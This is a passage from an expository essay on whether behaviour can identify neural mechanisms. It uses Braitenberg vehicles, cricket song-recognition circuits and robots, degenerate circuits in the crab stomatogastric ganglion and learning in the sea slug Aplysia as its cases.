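
$$v_R - v_L = (v_0 - w s_R) - (v_0 - w s_L) = w(s_L - s_R)$$

The two wirings turn the vehicle at the same rate, so nobody can use a record of its turning to work out which wiring it has. The table gives the speeds for a light on the left, with $v_0 = 1$, $w = 1$, $s_L = 0.8$ and $s_R = 0.6$. It includes crossed inhibition, the only other arrangement of this kind, which Braitenberg also described.

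| Wiring | Apparent attitude to light | Left motor | Right motor | Right minus left | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed excitation | Fear | 1.8 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Crossed excitation | Aggression | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Uncrossed inhibition | Love | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Crossed inhibition | Lingering, then wandering off | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Measuring speed distinguishes the aggressive wiring from the loving one, because their mean speeds are 1.7 and 0.3. The shape of the track would also distinguish them, because the radius of a turn is proportional to speed divided by turning rate. At this moment, the aggressive vehicle follows an arc nearly six times as wide.

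Other wirings can still produce the same turn. Suppose both sensors connect to the right motor, the left one exciting it and the right one inhibiting it, while the left motor always runs at 1. The right motor then runs at 1.2, the difference is again 0.2, and the mean speed is 1.1, so measuring speed rules this wiring out too. But no measurement of movement can rule out a wiring with an extra neuron in each crossed wire, active in the dark, where the sensor inhibits the neuron and the neuron inhibits the motor. If the neuron's activity is $h = 1 - s$ and the motor's speed is $2 - h$, the motor runs at $1 + s$, exactly as it does with plain crossed excitation, for every reading up to 1. Someone who opens the vehicle can tell the two apart, because cutting the direct wire leaves the motor running at 1, while destroying the extra neuron lets it run at 2.

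### Easy to invent, hard to infer

Braitenberg summed this up as a law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, the notes to a simulator written in Lisp, explains that guessing a structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that behaves in a given way. An inventor needs only one wiring that works and can follow its consequences forwards, but an analyst has to rule out every other wiring that could have produced the behaviour. In a passage that Quotewise reprints, Braitenberg reached the same conclusion as McCulloch and Pitts, that behaviour alone cannot identify a mechanism, and the vehicle with the extra neurons shows why.

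The number of candidate wirings also grows very quickly with the number of neurons. Two sensors can connect to two motors through four wires, each of which can be excitatory, inhibitory or absent. That gives 81 possible wirings, few enough to test one by one. Ten neurons that can connect to one another in any direction have 90 possible connections and about $10^{43}$ wirings, even if all the connections are equally strong.

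Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes another of Braitenberg's warnings, that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. The loving vehicle slows down and settles without measuring its distance from the lamp, remembering a goal or deciding when to stop, though someone watching might suppose that it does all three. The warning is useful, but biologists can also underestimate a mechanism's complexity, as the cricket will show.

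### Fear, love and a hundred billion neurons

In the table, each emotion word stands for a combination of speed and turning rate. Love and aggression have the same turning rate, and fear and aggression have the same speed. A machine with two wires can approach or flee something, so either behaviour is weak evidence of a feeling. But the vehicles do not show that an animal running from a light feels nothing, because a different mechanism could produce the same behaviour in the animal.

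They do suggest where to look for better evidence. A vehicle's motor speeds depend only on its current sensor readings, so when the lamp goes off, the fearful vehicle immediately returns to cruising at $v_0$. A frightened mouse stays wary after the danger has gone, and may leave food untouched. No vehicle of this kind can do that, because it has no internal state that persists after the stimulus ends.

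Bhatia and Banerjee also vary the strengths of the connections, and some sparks then stay close to the light while others stay farther away. In the equations above, a loving vehicle that faces the lamp stops where $w s = v_0$. With $v_0 = 1$, it stops at a reading of 1 if $w = 1$, and at a reading of 0.5, farther from the lamp, if $w = 2$. Changing one number is enough to produce what looks like a difference in temperament. Bhatia and Banerjee compare this number to the setting of a thermostat, and suggest very tentatively that it might resemble the rudiments of a human taste for spicy food. The resemblance is weak, because people's tastes change with hunger, company and experience, while the spark's setting never changes.

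Bhatia and Banerjee's step from four neurons to nearly 100 billion is much larger. They are right that larger networks can do more, but that gives no reason to think that anyone could understand a human brain as fully as a spark. We understand a spark because we can follow each wire from eye to flipper, and they say they kept its brain simple for that reason. The cricket would be a fairer test because the step is smaller. Its brain has up to a million neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *Neural Circuit in the Cricket Brain Detects the Rhythm of the Right*, and researchers have tried to explain one of its behaviours with four neurons.

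### A robot that follows cricket song

Male field crickets sing by rubbing their wings together, and females walk or fly towards the song. *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets* (Hedwig, 2016) describes the song of the Mediterranean species *Gryllus bimaculatus* as a tone of about 4.8 kilohertz, broken into pulses of 15 to 20 milliseconds with gaps of about the same length. Three to five pulses form a chirp, and a male produces three or four chirps a second. A female has to recognise the song of her own species and locate it. In *A simple latency-dependent spiking-neuron model of cricket phonotaxis*, Webb and Scutt (2000) proposed that four neurons could do both jobs at once, although the obvious explanation would use a separate circuit for each. They tested the idea on a robot.

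The robot's ears copy the cricket's. A cricket has an ear on each front leg, so close together that a sound would be almost equally loud at both. But air tubes connect the ears, so sound reaches each eardrum from the outside and, a little later, from the inside. The robot has two microphones 18 millimetres apart, a quarter of the song's wavelength. A circuit delays the signal from each microphone by 53 microseconds, a quarter of a cycle, and subtracts it from the signal of the other. When the song comes from the left, it reaches the right microphone a quarter of a cycle late. The circuit delays that signal by another quarter, which puts it half a cycle behind the left microphone's signal, so subtracting it doubles the left ear's output. In the right ear, the direct sound and the delayed sound from the left are both a quarter of a cycle late, so subtracting one from the other cancels them.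 The signals double and cancel in this way only near the song's pitch. Webb and Reeve, in *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour*, report that the robot consistently prefers a 4.7 kilohertz song to others, although it has no filter for pitch.

Behind each ear, an auditory neuron excites a motor neuron on the same side, and every spike of the motor neuron turns the robot to that side. Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, explain how this simple circuit also selects a rhythm:

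1. The auditory neuron on the louder side fires slightly earlier, and it immediately weakens the connection between the other auditory neuron and its motor neuron. Whichever side fires first therefore controls the turn.
2. A rapid series of spikes exhausts the connection to the motor neuron, which needs a gap to recover. Only the start of each pulse of sound has much effect.
3. One start is usually not enough to make the motor neuron fire. Several have to arrive before its voltage drains away.

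The connections don't recover between pulses that come too fast, and if the pulses come too slowly, each one's effect fades before the next arrives. The robot therefore turns only towards songs with a rhythm in between, although it has no part that recognises the right song.

Webb and Harrison describe trials in which the robot could turn on the spot but not move forward, like a cricket on a treadmill. They played it tones with pulses starting every 18 to 82 milliseconds. It followed those with intervals of 26 to 58 milliseconds, most closely between 34 and 50, and ignored the rest. Live female crickets have very similar preferences.

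Some other results had looked like strong evidence for a separate recognition circuit. When a song comes from directly overhead, a female cricket wanders as if she were tracking it, although it gives her no direction. If experimenters add a continuous tone from one side, she turns away from it, towards the side where the rhythm is clearer. Biologists had inferred that she filters the rhythm on each side and then compares the two. The robot did the same things without explicitly filtering or comparing anything. It wandered under the overhead song because its two sides were not perfectly matched, and it turned away from the tone because the tone masked the pulse starts on that side. The robot also chose between songs, although Webb and Scutt had not designed the circuit to make choices. When two loudspeakers played the same song, it settled on one of them, and on the louder one if they differed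 in volume. When pulses came every 40 milliseconds from one side and every 60 from the other, it chose the faster song, as crickets do.

These are better tests than the match on rhythm, because the circuit could easily have failed them. But a cricket with a separate recognition circuit would also pass them all, so they do little to favour one account over the other. The results do refute the argument that only a recogniser could produce this behaviour. Webb and Harrison claimed no more than that. They wrote that the evidence so far "does not require a more complex explanation", and that only further biological experiments could show whether crickets work this way. In the terms used earlier, they presented their circuit as a how-possibly model.

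Webb and Harrison also asked why a cricket has about 100,000 times as many neurons as the robot. This is partly because a cricket has to control six jointed legs and do many other things, so they gave a larger robot one more task. Many insects turn to counteract any rotation of the scene in front of them, which keeps them on a straight course. Webb and Harrison added this reflex to the song circuit's commands, but whenever the robot turned towards the song, the scene rotated and the reflex turned the robot back. The combination worked once they made each turn towards the song switch off the reflex.

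They then made the left motor run 20 per cent too fast. Without the reflex, the robot reached the loudspeaker in five of ten trials. With the reflex, it steered about as well as it had with evenly matched motors. So two working circuits needed an extra connection to work together in one robot, and the rules for such connections don't follow from either circuit on its own. This is a reason to doubt that we could understand a hundred billion neurons just by understanding how each one fires.

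### What live crickets did

Webb and Scutt had already found that the robot did not behave like a cricket when played a "split song", in which successive pulses come from opposite sides. This became the most informative experiment once biologists could measure a walking cricket's movements to the millisecond. Earlier treadmills had averaged them over half a second or more. The new measurements, which Hedwig reviews, showed that a female on a trackball steers left and right towards each pulse, with a delay of only 55 to 60 milliseconds. One pulse isn't enough to recognise a rhythm, so she can't be waiting to recognise the song before she steers. The robot's motor neurons usually need several pulse starts to fire, so the four-neuron circuit can't steer towards each pulse.

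In the model, the side that fires first controls the turn, so a cricket that hears sounds from both sides should turn towards the one that starts slightly earlier. Webb and Reeve report that live crickets did not do this.

Females do take account of the rhythm, but more slowly. A female who hears only chirps with the wrong rhythm doesn't approach them. If experimenters insert the same chirps into a song with the right rhythm, she steers towards them too, and this response fades over several seconds after the song stops. The cricket seems to have a fast steering reflex that responds to any pulse, and a separate recognition process that turns the reflex up or down. Hedwig suggests that this is useful outdoors, where leaves and other obstacles distort the song and a female who steered only towards a perfect rhythm would keep losing the male.

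Webb and Reeve rebuilt the model accordingly. A direct pathway now ran from the auditory neurons to the motors. A "gate" neuron normally blocked this pathway, but neurons that detected the rhythm silenced the gate. The new robot turned to every pulse of a split song and responded more strongly to bad chirps within a good song. It still did not move like a cricket when free to roam. Crickets walk in fairly straight segments, with pauses and sharp turns, but the robot approached the loudspeaker in smooth curves.

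They also had two candidate mechanisms for detecting the rhythm. One relied on connections that weaken with repeated use, as in the first robot, and produced preferences like a field cricket's. The other relied on a neuron whose voltage naturally oscillates at the rate of the song, and produced preferences like a bushcricket's. Webb and Reeve wrote in 2009 that it was not clear which mechanism, if either, field crickets used.

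### The circuit in the cricket's brain

Schöneich, Kostarakos and Hedwig (2015) answered this in *An auditory feature detection circuit for sound pattern recognition* by using fine electrodes to record from neurons in the brains of female crickets. They found a five-neuron circuit that uses neither of Webb and Reeve's mechanisms. Hedwig's review describes the circuit's steps and their timing.

A neuron called AN1 carries the song from the chest to the brain, copying the pulses whatever their rhythm. In the brain, the signal takes two routes to a neuron called LN3. On the direct route, AN1 excites LN3. On the delayed route, AN1 excites LN2, which inhibits LN5 for as long as the pulse lasts. LN5 produces no spikes, but when the inhibition ends, its voltage rebounds above the resting level. The rebound peaks about 40 milliseconds later and excites LN3.

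LN3 is a coincidence detector. A single pulse excites it weakly. If a second pulse follows at the right interval, its direct signal arrives while LN3 is still receiving the rebound from the first, and LN3 responds 2.3 times as strongly. With slower rhythms, the rebound and the next direct signal arrive at different times. With very fast ones, AN1 no longer responds to each pulse separately.

The fifth neuron, LN4, receives excitation from LN3 and inhibition from LN2. The inhibition outweighs the excitation after one pulse, but a second pulse at the right interval reverses this, and LN4 fires one or two spikes. Its responses to different rhythms closely match those of walking females. The rebound is the same size at sound levels from 50 to 80 decibels and for pulses from 10 to about 50 milliseconds long, which helps to explain how a cricket can recognise both near and distant songs.

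The parts of this circuit correspond to parts of a real cricket much better than the robot's do. Each neuron in the diagram stands for cells that researchers have recorded from and stained, and the delay is an electrical event that they can observe and can trigger by injecting current. The evidence for the connections is less direct. *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition* (Clemens, Schöneich and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers inferred them from where the cells overlap and the order in which they respond. Nobody had yet recorded from two of the cells at once to show that one acts on the other, and each of the five neurons may be several similar cells. There is better evidence for what AN1 does. When experimenters injected current into it while a cricket was walking towards a song, the cricket changed direction.

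The four-neuron model matches the cricket in several ways. Its auditory neurons correspond to AN1, the timing of signals matters more than their average rate, and steering needs very little processing. The cricket's steering is even simpler than the robot's, since it responds to single pulses and ignores rhythm. The model was wrong about how crickets compare the two sides, and wrong that recognition is a by-product of steering. Crickets have a separate recogniser, which was the more complicated explanation that the behaviour in 2000 had not required. The simplest model that fits is a sensible place to start, but its simplicity was not evidence that crickets work that way. The account of the real animal is also incomplete, because LN4 fires too sparsely and too late to command the steering, and biologists had not established whether recognition adjusts the steering reflex in the brain or in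 the chest.

### One circuit, many songs

Other cricket species sing in different rhythms, and their females have different preferences. Clemens and colleagues asked whether the circuit of *Gryllus bimaculatus* could also produce those preferences. They built a model of the five neurons and fitted it to the recordings, one neuron at a time, starting with AN1. They then generated 5 million variants by setting 45 parameters, such as delays and connection strengths, to random values, most of them between a tenth of the fitted value and ten times it. Only 9 per cent of the variants, about 450,000, responded selectively to any song.

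These included all the types of preference known in crickets. Females of some species choose songs by the length of each pulse, others by the period from one pulse to the next, and others by the proportion of time that sound fills. Some variants responded according to the length of the pauses, a preference biologists have seen only in bushcrickets. Only 2 per cent of the variants with a clear single preference were of this type, compared with 36 per cent for pulse length.

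*Gryllus bimaculatus* prefers a period of 30 to 40 milliseconds, and delaying LN5's signal by 21 milliseconds moves the model's preference to 50 milliseconds. Making the rebound larger and longer switches the preference from the period to the length of the pulse. Removing all the sources of inhibition and fatigue that Clemens and colleagues tested makes the model respond most strongly to a continuous tone. A wiring diagram alone therefore doesn't determine which song a female will approach. Changes to different parameters can also have similar effects on the preference. This is an example of degeneracy, in which different structures or settings produce the same function. Researchers have since counted it on a much larger scale in the stomach rhythm of crabs.

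Clemens and colleagues suggest that many species share this circuit and differ only in its settings. Their results show that this is possible but don't establish it, because their recordings come from one species. They propose a test that needs no electrodes. In a coincidence circuit, the length of a chirp's last pulse should hardly matter, because no pulse follows to coincide with its rebound. If females of a species respond differently when that length changes, the species probably recognises songs in some other way.

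Mann, Erregger and colleagues (2024) describe a harder case in *Resonant song recognition and the evolution of acoustic communication in crickets*. Males of the species *Anurogryllus muticus* produce a pulse every 8.5 milliseconds. Females approach this rhythm, but they also approach one with a period twice as long, which no other cricket is known to do. Of three very simple models that Mann and colleagues tried, only a single neuron with an oscillating voltage fitted this behaviour. However, a simplified version of the circuit shared by other crickets also produced the double preference once they added a form of inhibition that the full circuit already contains. The behaviour therefore rules out two of the simple models, but it doesn't show whether the females use an oscillating cell or a modified version of the shared circuit. Recordings from their brains could show which they use.

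## The stomach rhythm of crabs and lobsters: one rhythm from many circuits

In the cricket model, changing the settings of one circuit produced many different song preferences, whereas in the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters, very different settings can all produce the same rhythm. This circuit is part of the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles. Biologists know the ganglion's wiring and can recognise each type of neuron by its activity. They can also remove the ganglion and keep it in a dish of salt water, where it keeps producing its rhythm.

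The pyloric rhythm, which helps the animal filter its food, has three phases. It starts with a burst of spikes from the pacemaker, a group of one anterior burster neuron and two pyloric dilator neurons. The lateral pyloric neuron (LP) fires next, followed by five to eight pyloric neurons (PY). In 99 lobsters, the cycle took 1.5 seconds on average.

The pacemaker doesn't need input from the other cells to burst. All the chemical synapses in the circuit are inhibitory, so each burst silences LP and PY. When the burst ends, both rebound, as the cricket's LN5 does after inhibition. LP usually recovers first because the pacemaker inhibits it mainly through a fast synapse and inhibits PY mainly through a slow one, whose effect takes longer to wear off. PY then inhibits LP, and the next pacemaker burst silences both.

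### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal must set the strengths in this circuit. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons, one for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY cells. Each model neuron has seven types of ion channel and a leak, described by equations like those Hodgkin and Huxley wrote for the squid axon. The conductance of each channel type measures how easily current flows through those channels, and it rises with their number in the membrane.

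From a library of almost 1.7 million model neurons, they picked five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like the real cells in isolation. They then gave each of the seven synapses a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS), the unit of conductance. For the three synapses onto PY they also tried 1 nS. Simulating every combination took several months:

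$$\underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{neurons}} \times \underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{synapses}} = 150 \times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

Prinz and colleagues first kept the circuits whose bursts came in the right order, and called them pyloric-like. They then compared 15 features of the rhythm with recordings from the 99 lobsters, including the length of the cycle, the length of each burst and when in the cycle each burst starts. A circuit passed only if every feature was within two standard deviations of that feature's average in the lobsters. For example, the cycle had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds. They then chose three passing circuits with fast, medium and slow rhythms and looked for others that closely matched each one. The last row of the table shows the result for the medium rhythm.

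| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| All three cells burst regularly; the pacemaker stops before LP starts; LP starts and stops before PY does | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features also fall within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 features also fall within 10% of the chosen circuit's | 633 | 0.003% |

Many of the failures had a neuron that stayed silent, fired continuously or burst irregularly. Others produced three phases in the wrong order.

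Prinz and colleagues show two of the passing circuits with voltage traces that look almost the same, although every channel and synapse strength plotted for them differs at least threefold. The cells can also differ a great deal. All 150 combinations of model neurons produced a realistic rhythm with at least some synapse strengths, including the two combinations below. The numbers are conductances in millisiemens per square centimetre of membrane.

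| Cell and channel | First combination | Second combination |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, slow calcium | 6 | 2 |
| Pacemaker, transient potassium | 50 | 10 |
| LP, delayed-rectifier potassium | 100 | 25 |
| LP, calcium-dependent potassium | 5 | 0 |
| PY, sodium | 200 | 500 |
| PY, transient calcium | 10 | 2.5 |

The second LP cell has none of the calcium-dependent potassium channels found in the first. For six of the seven synapses, every strength from 0 to 100 nS occurred in at least one passing circuit. A synapse with a strength of 0 is missing, so the passing circuits don't all have the same wiring diagram.

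### What the rhythm says about the circuit

We can put these counts into the odds formula. Suppose that all 20,250,000 circuits are equally probable at the start. Observing a realistic rhythm eliminates the 97.8 per cent that can't produce one, and makes each of the others about 45 times as probable as before. This is substantial evidence, but the odds between any two of the 452,516 remaining circuits are still one to one, and the probability that a particular one is correct is only about two in a million. Even a close match to the medium rhythm leaves 633 candidates.

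The rhythm reveals much more about some parts of the circuit than others. Half of all the simulated circuits had a synapse from LP to PY stronger than 3 nS, but only 0.1 per cent of the passing circuits did. This shifts the odds from even to about a thousand to one in favour of a weak synapse. Biologists had already found that this synapse is weak in real animals. All six strengths of the fast synapse from the pacemaker to PY were equally common among the passing circuits, so the rhythm gives no evidence about that synapse's strength.

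The exact number of survivors means little, because a finer grid of strengths would have produced more. Much simpler model neurons can give a similar result. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes circuits of such neurons that produce the pyloric order with closely matched timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of the range allowed.

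Only measurements can show whether real animals use this freedom and how much their circuits differ. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out how nature builds circuits.

### Healthy crabs differ too

*Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) reports such measurements for three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs. The largest values were 3.1, 4.0 and 2.9 times the smallest. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports that later work on channels and gene expression found two- to sixfold ranges between animals.

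Real crabs therefore vary, but much less than the model circuits, whose synapses differed up to a hundredfold. The Transmitter's *In hot water* reports that the ratios between certain channels stay stable from crab to crab, even though the amounts differ. These stable ratios suggest that something in the cell coordinates its channels, and many models assume that neurons adjust their channels in response to their own activity.

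Alonso, Rue and Marder explored a model of this kind in *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage of prior perturbations* (2023). The model neuron adds or removes channels until its activity reaches a target. In one run, the activity looked right after five minutes, but the conductances kept drifting, and by fifty minutes the cell was firing continuously instead of in bursts. If real neurons drift in this way, even a single animal may not have one fixed set of conductances.

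### Why an average neuron can fail

A neuron model built from average conductances can behave differently from every neuron that was averaged. Modellers usually deal with variation by averaging, for example by measuring each conductance in many crabs and building one neuron from the averages. Golowasch and colleagues tested this method on 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances. They found 164 that fired a single spike in each burst, but a neuron built from the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes in each burst.

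| Model neuron | Sodium conductance | Delayed-rectifier potassium conductance | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

A neuron fires only once if it has too little potassium current to end the first spike or too little sodium current to start a second. Example 1 has plenty of sodium conductance but little potassium, while example 3 has the opposite. A neuron halfway between them has 225 of sodium and 60 of potassium, which is enough of both. Another of the model neurons had almost exactly these values and fired more than one spike per burst, though its other conductances differed from those of examples 1 and 3.

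On a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, the single-spike neurons form an L, and their average falls in the empty space between its arms. Averaging two working neurons is safe if every point on the straight line between them also works, but a line from one arm of the L to the other crosses the empty space. Staying near the average doesn't help either. When Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 neurons from within one standard deviation of it, allowing for how the conductances varied together, only 28 per cent fired single spikes.

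Averaging worked for the neurons that fired several spikes, but separate measurements can't show in advance whether it will work. Measuring sodium in one group of crabs and potassium in another would show only that both tend to be low. To find the L, an experimenter has to measure both in the same cell. Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009) took this approach with the pyloric circuit in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*. They measured several properties of cells and synapses in each crab and compared them with that crab's rhythm.

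This is a problem for anyone who judges a model by its behaviour. A model with the right parts and accurate average values may fail to reproduce the rhythm. Its builder may then adjust the values until it does, and end up with a combination that no crab has. Golowasch and colleagues suspected that some of the fine-tuning of models in neuroscience compensates for the failure of averaging rather than for measurement errors.

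### Heat, acid and potassium

Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, point out that Prinz and colleagues simulated each circuit under only one condition. The 452,516 circuits that passed were equivalent under that condition but might not be under another. Hormones and other chemicals constantly alter the real circuit, and Prinz and colleagues themselves wrote that requiring the models to work under those changes too might rule out many of them.

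Marder's laboratory has tested the idea on real crabs by warming them, since temperature affects every channel and synapse at once. Biologists describe the effect on a process by its $Q_{10}$, the factor by which its rate changes when the temperature rises by 10°C:

$$\frac{\text{rate at } T_2}{\text{rate at } T_1} = Q_{10}^{\,(T_2 - T_1)/10}$$

Marder gives $Q_{10}$ values between 1.5 and 4 for many biological processes. Between 7°C and 23°C, a process with a $Q_{10}$ of 1.5 becomes about 1.9 times as fast, while one with a $Q_{10}$ of 4 becomes about 9 times as fast. The rhythm speeds up too, but its three phases keep their places in the cycle in virtually every crab, even though you would expect such uneven changes to disrupt the circuit's timing. Random searches rarely find model settings that tolerate heat this well, which suggests that crabs have far fewer workable settings than a test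 at one temperature would indicate.

At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes", differently in each animal. The Transmitter reports that different cells fail first, at different temperatures. Some of this variation comes from the animal's history. Circuits from crabs caught in four different years all looked normal at the laboratory's standard 11°C. By 31°C, the circuits of crabs caught in 2006 and 2016 had gone silent, but those of crabs caught in 2012 and 2021, when the ocean was warmer, still had robust rhythms.

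Changing the acidity gives similar results. In *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) tested 15 ganglia in salt water from pH 5.5 (strongly acid for a crab) to pH 10.4 (strongly alkaline). The normal value was 7.8. The rhythm generally held up from pH 6.1 to 8.8, although many ion channels are sensitive to changes in that range. At the extremes, the ganglia differed from one another. At pH 10.4, for example, one had a slow, weak rhythm while another kept a strong one.

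Marder writes that salt water with extra potassium can also leave changes in the circuit that last for many hours and become visible only when experimenters challenge it again. Two challenges can also interact. In the models of Alonso and Marder's *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020), a circuit that withstands a drug at one temperature may fail with the same drug at another.

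*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tested 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but different settings. The rhythms survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels. This fits Prinz and colleagues' finding that changing the neurons while keeping the synapses the same could turn a realistic order of bursts into silence or disorder.

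Where experimenters measure the behaviour also matters. Jacquerie, DiMartino and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation of the effects of temperature on a motor system*, recorded from the crab's nerves and stomach muscles together while warming them. The nerves kept their rhythm, but the muscles' contractions declined. A model that reproduced the nerve activity perfectly could still be wrong about what the stomach does in warm water.

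### A perturbation that separates two circuits, and one that doesn't

Warming or acidifying a whole ganglion shows that crabs differ, but not exactly how. Powell, Marder and Nusbaum (2021) ran a more controlled test on the gastric mill rhythm, a slower rhythm from the same ganglion. Experimenters can start this rhythm either by stimulating a neuron that projects to the ganglion or by applying a peptide, a small signalling molecule. The two methods produce similar rhythms through circuits that use different neurons and mechanisms.

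Powell and colleagues then applied a hormone, and the two rhythms responded differently, even though the hormone activated the same current in the same neuron in both. The difference therefore came from the rest of the circuit. But when they stimulated a sensory neuron instead, both rhythms responded in much the same way, although that neuron acted through different synapses in each.

An experimenter who had tried only the sensory neuron might have concluded that there was only one circuit. A matching response is weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless the perturbation affects something that differs between the candidate mechanisms. Paclet and Duprat conclude that calling two circuits equivalent makes no sense without specifying the output and the perturbation.

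### Is it one mechanism or many?

One interpretation of these results is that the rhythm isn't enough to identify the mechanism, since hundreds of thousands of circuits fit it equally well. Another is that all healthy crabs share one mechanism, in which a pacemaker inhibits two kinds of follower neuron that rebound at different speeds. On this second view, the exact conductances matter little.

The first reading is correct about what anyone can infer from the rhythm alone. As with the mantelpiece clocks, looking inside a particular crab can show which circuit it has, but healthy crabs will still have different circuits.

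There is some mathematical support for the second reading. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, studied how far a three-cell model of this circuit can stray from its best settings. Near those settings, its performance is roughly

$$F \approx F_{\max} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i u_i^2$$

Here each $u_i$ is the distance moved along one combination of the 20 channel parameters, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly that combination affects performance. For a given loss of performance, the permitted distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. Bauer and colleagues found values of $\lambda$ that differed by a factor of about $10^{10}$, so some combinations can vary 100,000 times as much as others with the same effect. The rhythm tightly constrains a few combinations and leaves the rest almost free.

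Real crabs show a similar pattern. *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (2022) reports that the parameters that varied least between animals had the most influence on the circuit's timing. An explanation of the rhythm could reasonably specify these parameters and leave out those that hardly matter.

The wiring diagram is only part of the shared mechanism, because nearly 98 per cent of the circuits that Prinz and colleagues built from it failed to produce a realistic rhythm. An explanation also has to include the relations between strengths that make the diagram work. Which details it can omit depends on the question. A biologist can ignore most of the differences between crabs when asking why crabs in general have a three-phase rhythm, but not when asking why one crab's rhythm fails at a lower temperature than another's, because those differences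 are probably the answer.

Even the shared explanation based on fast and slow synapses has exceptions. In one model circuit, Prinz and colleagues found a strong slow synapse from the pacemaker to LP and a fairly strong fast one to PY, the reverse of the usual arrangement. PY fired before LP, as the explanation predicts. But when they kept the synapses and replaced the neurons with other versions, one of the resulting circuits fired in the normal order.

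## Learning in a sea slug and the case for explaining the mind by neurons

The crab's stomach circuit keeps the same rhythm while its settings vary, but learning changes behaviour, so experimenters can look for what changed in the animal to produce it. Eric Kandel and colleagues began doing this in the 1960s with *Aplysia californica*, a large sea slug, and Kandel shared the 2000 Nobel Prize in medicine for the results. Their account of how the slug learns is probably the neuroreductionist programme's most admired success, so it is a good case for examining how much such a success proves.

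### What changes when a slug learns

According to the review *A Cellular Mechanism of Classical Conditioning*, the slug has only about 10,000 neurons. Many are so large and distinctive that researchers can find the same cell in every animal. Besides a simple animal, researchers needed simple kinds of learning with strict definitions.

If you touch an *Aplysia*'s siphon, the spout through which it expels water, the slug pulls in its gill. Sensory neurons serving the siphon excite the gill's motor neurons, both directly and through other neurons. When nothing follows repeated touches, the slug responds less and less, which is called habituation. After a shock to the tail, it responds strongly even to a light touch, which is called sensitisation. If a touch comes just before each shock, the slug comes to respond to that touch more strongly than it would after the shocks alone. This is classical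 conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov studied in dogs.

Kandel's group traced all three to the synapses between the sensory and motor neurons. In habituation, the sensory neuron's endings release less transmitter. In sensitisation they release more, through a chain of reactions:

1. The tail shock excites facilitator neurons, which release serotonin onto the endings of the sensory neurons.
2. The serotonin binds to receptors that switch on an enzyme, adenylyl cyclase, which makes a small messenger molecule called cyclic AMP.
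3. Cyclic AMP frees the active part of another enzyme, protein kinase A (PKA), which attaches phosphate groups to proteins.
4. This closes some of the potassium channels that help to end a spike, so each spike now lasts longer, more calcium enters the ending, and the ending releases more transmitter.
5. After repeated shocks, PKA also activates CREB, a protein that turns genes on. The cell then makes new proteins and grows new synapses, and the change can last for days or weeks.

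Interventions support the early steps. When the researchers injected cyclic AMP or the active part of PKA into a sensory neuron, its synapse became stronger without any shock. When they injected a protein that inhibits PKA, serotonin no longer strengthened the synapse.

In conditioning, the shock releases serotonin onto many sensory neurons at once, yet the slug learns mainly about the touch that came before the shock. This is because calcium enters a sensory neuron when it fires, and the calcium makes adenylyl cyclase respond more strongly to serotonin arriving soon afterwards. In 1983, Kandel's group made individual sensory neurons fire by injecting current instead of touching the slug. A tail shock strengthened a neuron's synapse more if the neuron had fired just before the shock than if the firing and the shock came at separate times.

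In the slug, conditioning looks like sensitisation with one extra requirement on timing. This let psychologists think of the two as related, although they had previously treated them as different in kind.

### An alphabet of cellular processes

Hawkins and Kandel went further in their 1984 paper "Is There a Cell-Biological Alphabet for Simple Forms of Learning?" They proposed that animals combine a few cellular processes to produce more complex kinds of learning, as writers combine letters into words. Their examples included blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin had discovered in rats.

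Suppose a slug has learned that a touch on the siphon precedes a shock. An experimenter now touches the siphon and another patch of skin, the mantle, together before every shock. Blocking means that the slug learns little about the mantle, even though a touch there is always followed by a shock. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner described this kind of result in 1972 with a rule that can be written as

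$$\Delta V_i = k\left(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\right)$$

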